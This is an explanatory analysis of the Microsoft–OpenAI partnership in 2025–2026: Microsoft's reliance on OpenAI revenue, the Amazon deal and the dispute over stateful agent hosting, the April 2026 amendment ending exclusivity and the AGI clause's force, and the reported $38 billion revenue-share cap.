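Critics worry that Microsoft's AI business relies too heavily on OpenAI. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI provided more than half of that business, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. Corden (2026) put the share at around 70% and presented it as a serious risk in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. The estimates depend on what counts as AI revenue. If OpenAI's $24.1 billion was 70% of the total, Microsoft earned about $10 billion from all its other AI customers.

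Microsoft's stake in OpenAI makes this dependence riskier because its losses would come at the same time. If OpenAI could no longer raise money, its shares would lose value, it might be unable to pay for the Azure services it had ordered, and its revenue-share payments could shrink. Microsoft would also have data center capacity to fill, having spent $29.9 billion on property and equipment in the December 2025 quarter, almost twice as much as a year earlier. It could rent that capacity to other customers, but a failure at OpenAI would probably coincide with weaker demand for AI computing in general, and therefore lower prices.

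Microsoft has responded by widening its range of models and customers. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) described a shift towards a mix of in-house and third-party models. Even if all of OpenAI's payments had been for Azure, they could have made up at most about a quarter of Azure's sales of more than $100 billion a year. Other customers also accounted for more than half of Microsoft's backlog in December 2025, and the total backlog had risen to $677 billion by the end of September 2026.

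These figures make it unlikely that trouble at OpenAI would threaten Microsoft as a whole, but the risk to its AI business is greater. The Next Web reported that a Microsoft executive had told staff to use OpenAI's model by default. One of the main alternatives comes from Anthropic, in which Microsoft also owns a stake. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that stake in the June 2026 quarter, and TechCrunch noted that Anthropic had helped to increase Microsoft's bookings. Adding Anthropic makes Microsoft less exposed to problems specific to OpenAI, but Microsoft would then also rely on Anthropic, and a fall in demand for AI would affect both developers.

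## Why were the AGI test and the exclusivity dropped after six months?

On 27 February 2026, four months after the October agreement, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon, whose cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is Azure's largest competitor. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and another $35 billion if certain conditions were met. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS and agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips.

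The two companies also planned to build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for AI agents. Customers would use it through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building applications on AI models. AWS would also be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build and manage teams of agents. These two products, rather than Amazon's investment, brought OpenAI into conflict with Microsoft.

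### A service that remembers

Suppose a company wants an AI model to chase an unpaid invoice. With a stateless API, the company's software sends the invoice to the model, which writes a reminder email for the customer. When the customer replies two days later, the model has no record of the case, so the software has to send the invoice, the reminder and the reply together. With a stateful service, the software sends only the reply. The service has stored the earlier documents and a record of which accounting tools the agent may use, so it can continue from where it stopped.

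*OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that the difference mattered legally because Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's stateless APIs did not cover a runtime environment. The product also had a practical purpose, since agents that wait for human approval or work across several tools need somewhere to keep track of what they have done.

In practice, though, stateless and stateful access are hard to tell apart. A language model does not normally remember past requests, so a stateful service stores a record of them and gives the model the relevant parts at each step. Each step therefore looks much like a stateless request. Microsoft would lose little if the model ran on Azure and Amazon stored only the record, but if the model ran on Amazon's machines, Microsoft could argue that Amazon was selling the same access under another name. OpenAI's announcement suggests that the model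 would run on Amazon's machines, since OpenAI planned to use Amazon's Trainium chips to meet demand for the new environment.

### The joint statement and the threat to sue

In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that the Amazon deal changed none of the October terms (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products. The definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it stayed the same. Azure remained the exclusive host for stateless APIs, including any stateless requests arising from the work with Amazon. The companies added that the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so Microsoft would receive a share of the revenue from sales through Amazon.

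Microsoft conceded a good deal in this statement. The October announcement had reserved API access for Azure without the word "stateless", which Altman had added on BG2. Microsoft now accepted the narrower term in writing and agreed that collaborations like the one with Amazon "were always contemplated under our agreements".

The companies wrote in the statement that Azure would continue to host Frontier, but *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reports that only customers who bought Frontier directly from OpenAI would use it on Azure, while those who bought it through Amazon would use it on Bedrock.

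On 18 March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI over Frontier, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). Microsoft held that all access to OpenAI's models had to go through Azure, according to Techzine's *Microsoft is considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon*. "We know our contract," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, adding that the company was prepared to sue. BTW Media's *Microsoft weighs legal challenge over Amazon OpenAI cloud deal* points out that the $50 billion in some headlines was Amazon's investment in OpenAI, although those headlines gave the impression of a dispute over a cloud contract worth that much.

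*Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft did not take legal action. A lawsuit would have been awkward after the February statement, and winning it could have been expensive. GeekWire found in regulatory filings that Amazon's remaining $35 billion would lapse if its cloud partnership with OpenAI ended. As a large OpenAI shareholder and supplier, Microsoft had little reason to put that money at risk.

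OpenAI wanted the restriction gone as well. In an internal memo in April, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, called demand through Amazon "frankly staggering", as Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reported. She wrote that the Microsoft partnership had been "foundational to our success" but had limited OpenAI's ability to reach businesses that preferred other platforms, which for many of them meant Amazon's Bedrock, according to GeekWire. As a sales chief writing to her own staff, Dresser may well have exaggerated demand, but the memo shows that OpenAI considered Azure exclusivity a drawback two weeks before it ended.

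### The April terms

Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) announced the amendment on 27 April in almost identical texts. The table compares it with the October agreement.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may offer its products | APIs on Azure only until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support them |
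| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Continues | Ends |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI; no cap announced | Through 2030 at the same percentage, whatever OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Research IP | Microsoft's rights last through 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Verifies any declaration of AGI by OpenAI | Not mentioned |
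| Compute thresholds | Apply if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone declares it | Not mentioned |
| Additional Azure purchase | $250 billion | Not mentioned |

The new cloud rule settled the Frontier dispute in OpenAI's favour, since it no longer mattered whether a product was stateless, stateful or an API at all. Microsoft got a head start for Azure, but the companies did not say how long it would last, and it may be short. Within days of the amendment, Amazon was offering GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's main models, and expected to add GPT-5.5 in the following weeks, according to Stocktwits' *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Feels ‘Very Good’ About New OpenAI Deal*. The exception to the head start is oddly worded. Read literally, it lets OpenAI launch a product elsewhere first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support it.

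Microsoft's gain on its own sales is easier to measure. It had been paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. On $1 billion of sales, Microsoft would have paid OpenAI $200 million, which it would keep under the amendment. But it also faces more competition for those sales, because Amazon can offer the same models.

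OpenAI's $250 billion purchase probably survived the amendment. Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts was larger at the end of September 2026 than before the amendment, which would be hard to explain if OpenAI had cancelled most of its order. At the end of October, 24matins still described the purchase as planned.

The companies had announced no further change to the terms by early December 2026. Some later articles can suggest otherwise. For example, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) says in late July that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but it describes the April revision.

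### How much of the AGI clause is left

Neither company announced the end of the AGI clause, but observers inferred it from the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which the companies applied to the revenue share. Willison wrote that, "as far as I can tell", the companies were declaring the clause dead, and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. Foley and The Decoder also read the amendment this way.

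They are right about the parts worth the most money. Microsoft's exclusive rights have ended without a verdict from the panel, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments no longer depend on one. Microsoft's licence to models and products already covered those developed after AGI, so it had no AGI condition for the amendment to remove.

It is less certain whether a declaration of AGI still affects research IP. The companies described the April document as an amended agreement, and terms that an amendment doesn't change normally stay in force. If the October terms on research IP and compute did, the panel could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods before the end of 2030, and a declaration of AGI could still lift the compute thresholds. The companies may instead have deleted these terms and not thought the change worth announcing. Either way, OpenAI now has much less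 to gain from declaring AGI, because doing so would not reduce its revenue-share payments or let it use more cloud providers.

### What the cap is worth

The companies did not publish the cap. The Information reported in May that it was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement, and that OpenAI might otherwise have paid as much as $135 billion through 2030. The difference is the $97 billion saving in The Information's headline. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Palyekar, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*).

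At the reported rate of 20%, OpenAI reaches the cap after $190 billion of revenue (38 / 0.20), so the cap saves it money only if its revenue over the period exceeds that amount. Payments of $135 billion would have required $675 billion of revenue (135 / 0.20), so the estimated saving depends on OpenAI growing extremely fast. If its revenue came to $300 billion instead, it would have owed $60 billion without the cap, and the saving would be $22 billion.

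OpenAI would reach the $38 billion cap in 2028 if it met its revenue targets, according to MT Newswires' *OpenAI Poised for $97 Billion in Savings Through 2030* (2026), which summarizes The Information's report. It could then stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, at least two years before the payments were due to end. It is unclear from public reports whether the cap includes what OpenAI had paid before April 2026. If it does, OpenAI will reach it sooner.

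### Why the companies agreed

The companies gave only general reasons. They said they wanted to simplify the partnership, and cited "flexibility, certainty and a focus on delivering the benefits of AI broadly". They did not mention Amazon, a share offering or AGI, so any more specific explanation comes from reporting or inference.

The conflict over Amazon is the best-supported explanation. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's plan to sell through AWS was the immediate trigger, and that Altman and Nadella personally negotiated the changes over several weeks. The timing is consistent with this, as is the term allowing OpenAI to offer every product on every cloud, which removed Microsoft's grounds for a lawsuit. Foley observed that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was in part formally approving what was already happening.

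But the Amazon conflict does not explain the changes to the revenue share, because Microsoft could have let OpenAI sell through AWS and still collected an uncapped percentage of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

OpenAI's planned share offering is a better explanation for the cap. Under the October terms, anyone valuing OpenAI had to guess when the panel might end one of the company's largest expenses. The cap fixes the most OpenAI can owe. Palyekar reported that it could help OpenAI make a stronger case to investors, and that some executives thought an offering could come by the end of the year. OpenAI was targeting a valuation of up to $1 trillion when it filed its paperwork in June, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026). By GeekWire's reading of the filings, an offering before 2029 would also release Amazon's remaining $35 billion.

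This is still an inference about motive, and OpenAI did not appear to be in a hurry to list. When it announced the filing, it said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while". Even with the cap, market watchers quoted by Mawson (2026), in *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*, still counted the revenue share among OpenAI's financial burdens that month, along with thin margins and continuing losses.

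Microsoft's reasons for giving up as much as $97 billion are less clear, but one is that it might never have received the money. Under the October terms, a verdict in 2028 would have stopped the payments that year, and if OpenAI meets its targets, the cap will stop them at about the same time. In that case, Microsoft will receive roughly what it would have received if the panel had verified AGI in 2028. That is a bad deal for anyone who thinks AGI is decades away, as Nadella's 10% growth test implied, but a reasonable one for a company that would rather not have its payments depend on the verdict. If OpenAI grows more slowly, Microsoft loses less to the cap and still collects through 2030, even if OpenAI reaches AGI before then.

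On Microsoft's earnings call two days later, Nadella defended the amendment by saying that Microsoft had "a frontier model, royalty-free", with rights until 2032, and planned to exploit it fully, as quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said on the same call that demand for Azure exceeded capacity and that she expected the shortage to last at least through 2026, according to the transcript from Microsoft (2026). The shortage made exclusivity less valuable, because if some of OpenAI's customers moved to Amazon, Microsoft could sell the capacity they freed to others.

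Analysts at Directions on Microsoft, the research firm where Foley works, suggested other motives. Wes Miller thought the amendment should help distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking in its customers. David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while working more with Anthropic. Berry's account fits Microsoft's behaviour better. Nadella told investors on the call that the number of customers using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Microsoft's platform had doubled in a quarter. There is no public evidence that regulators influenced the negotiations.
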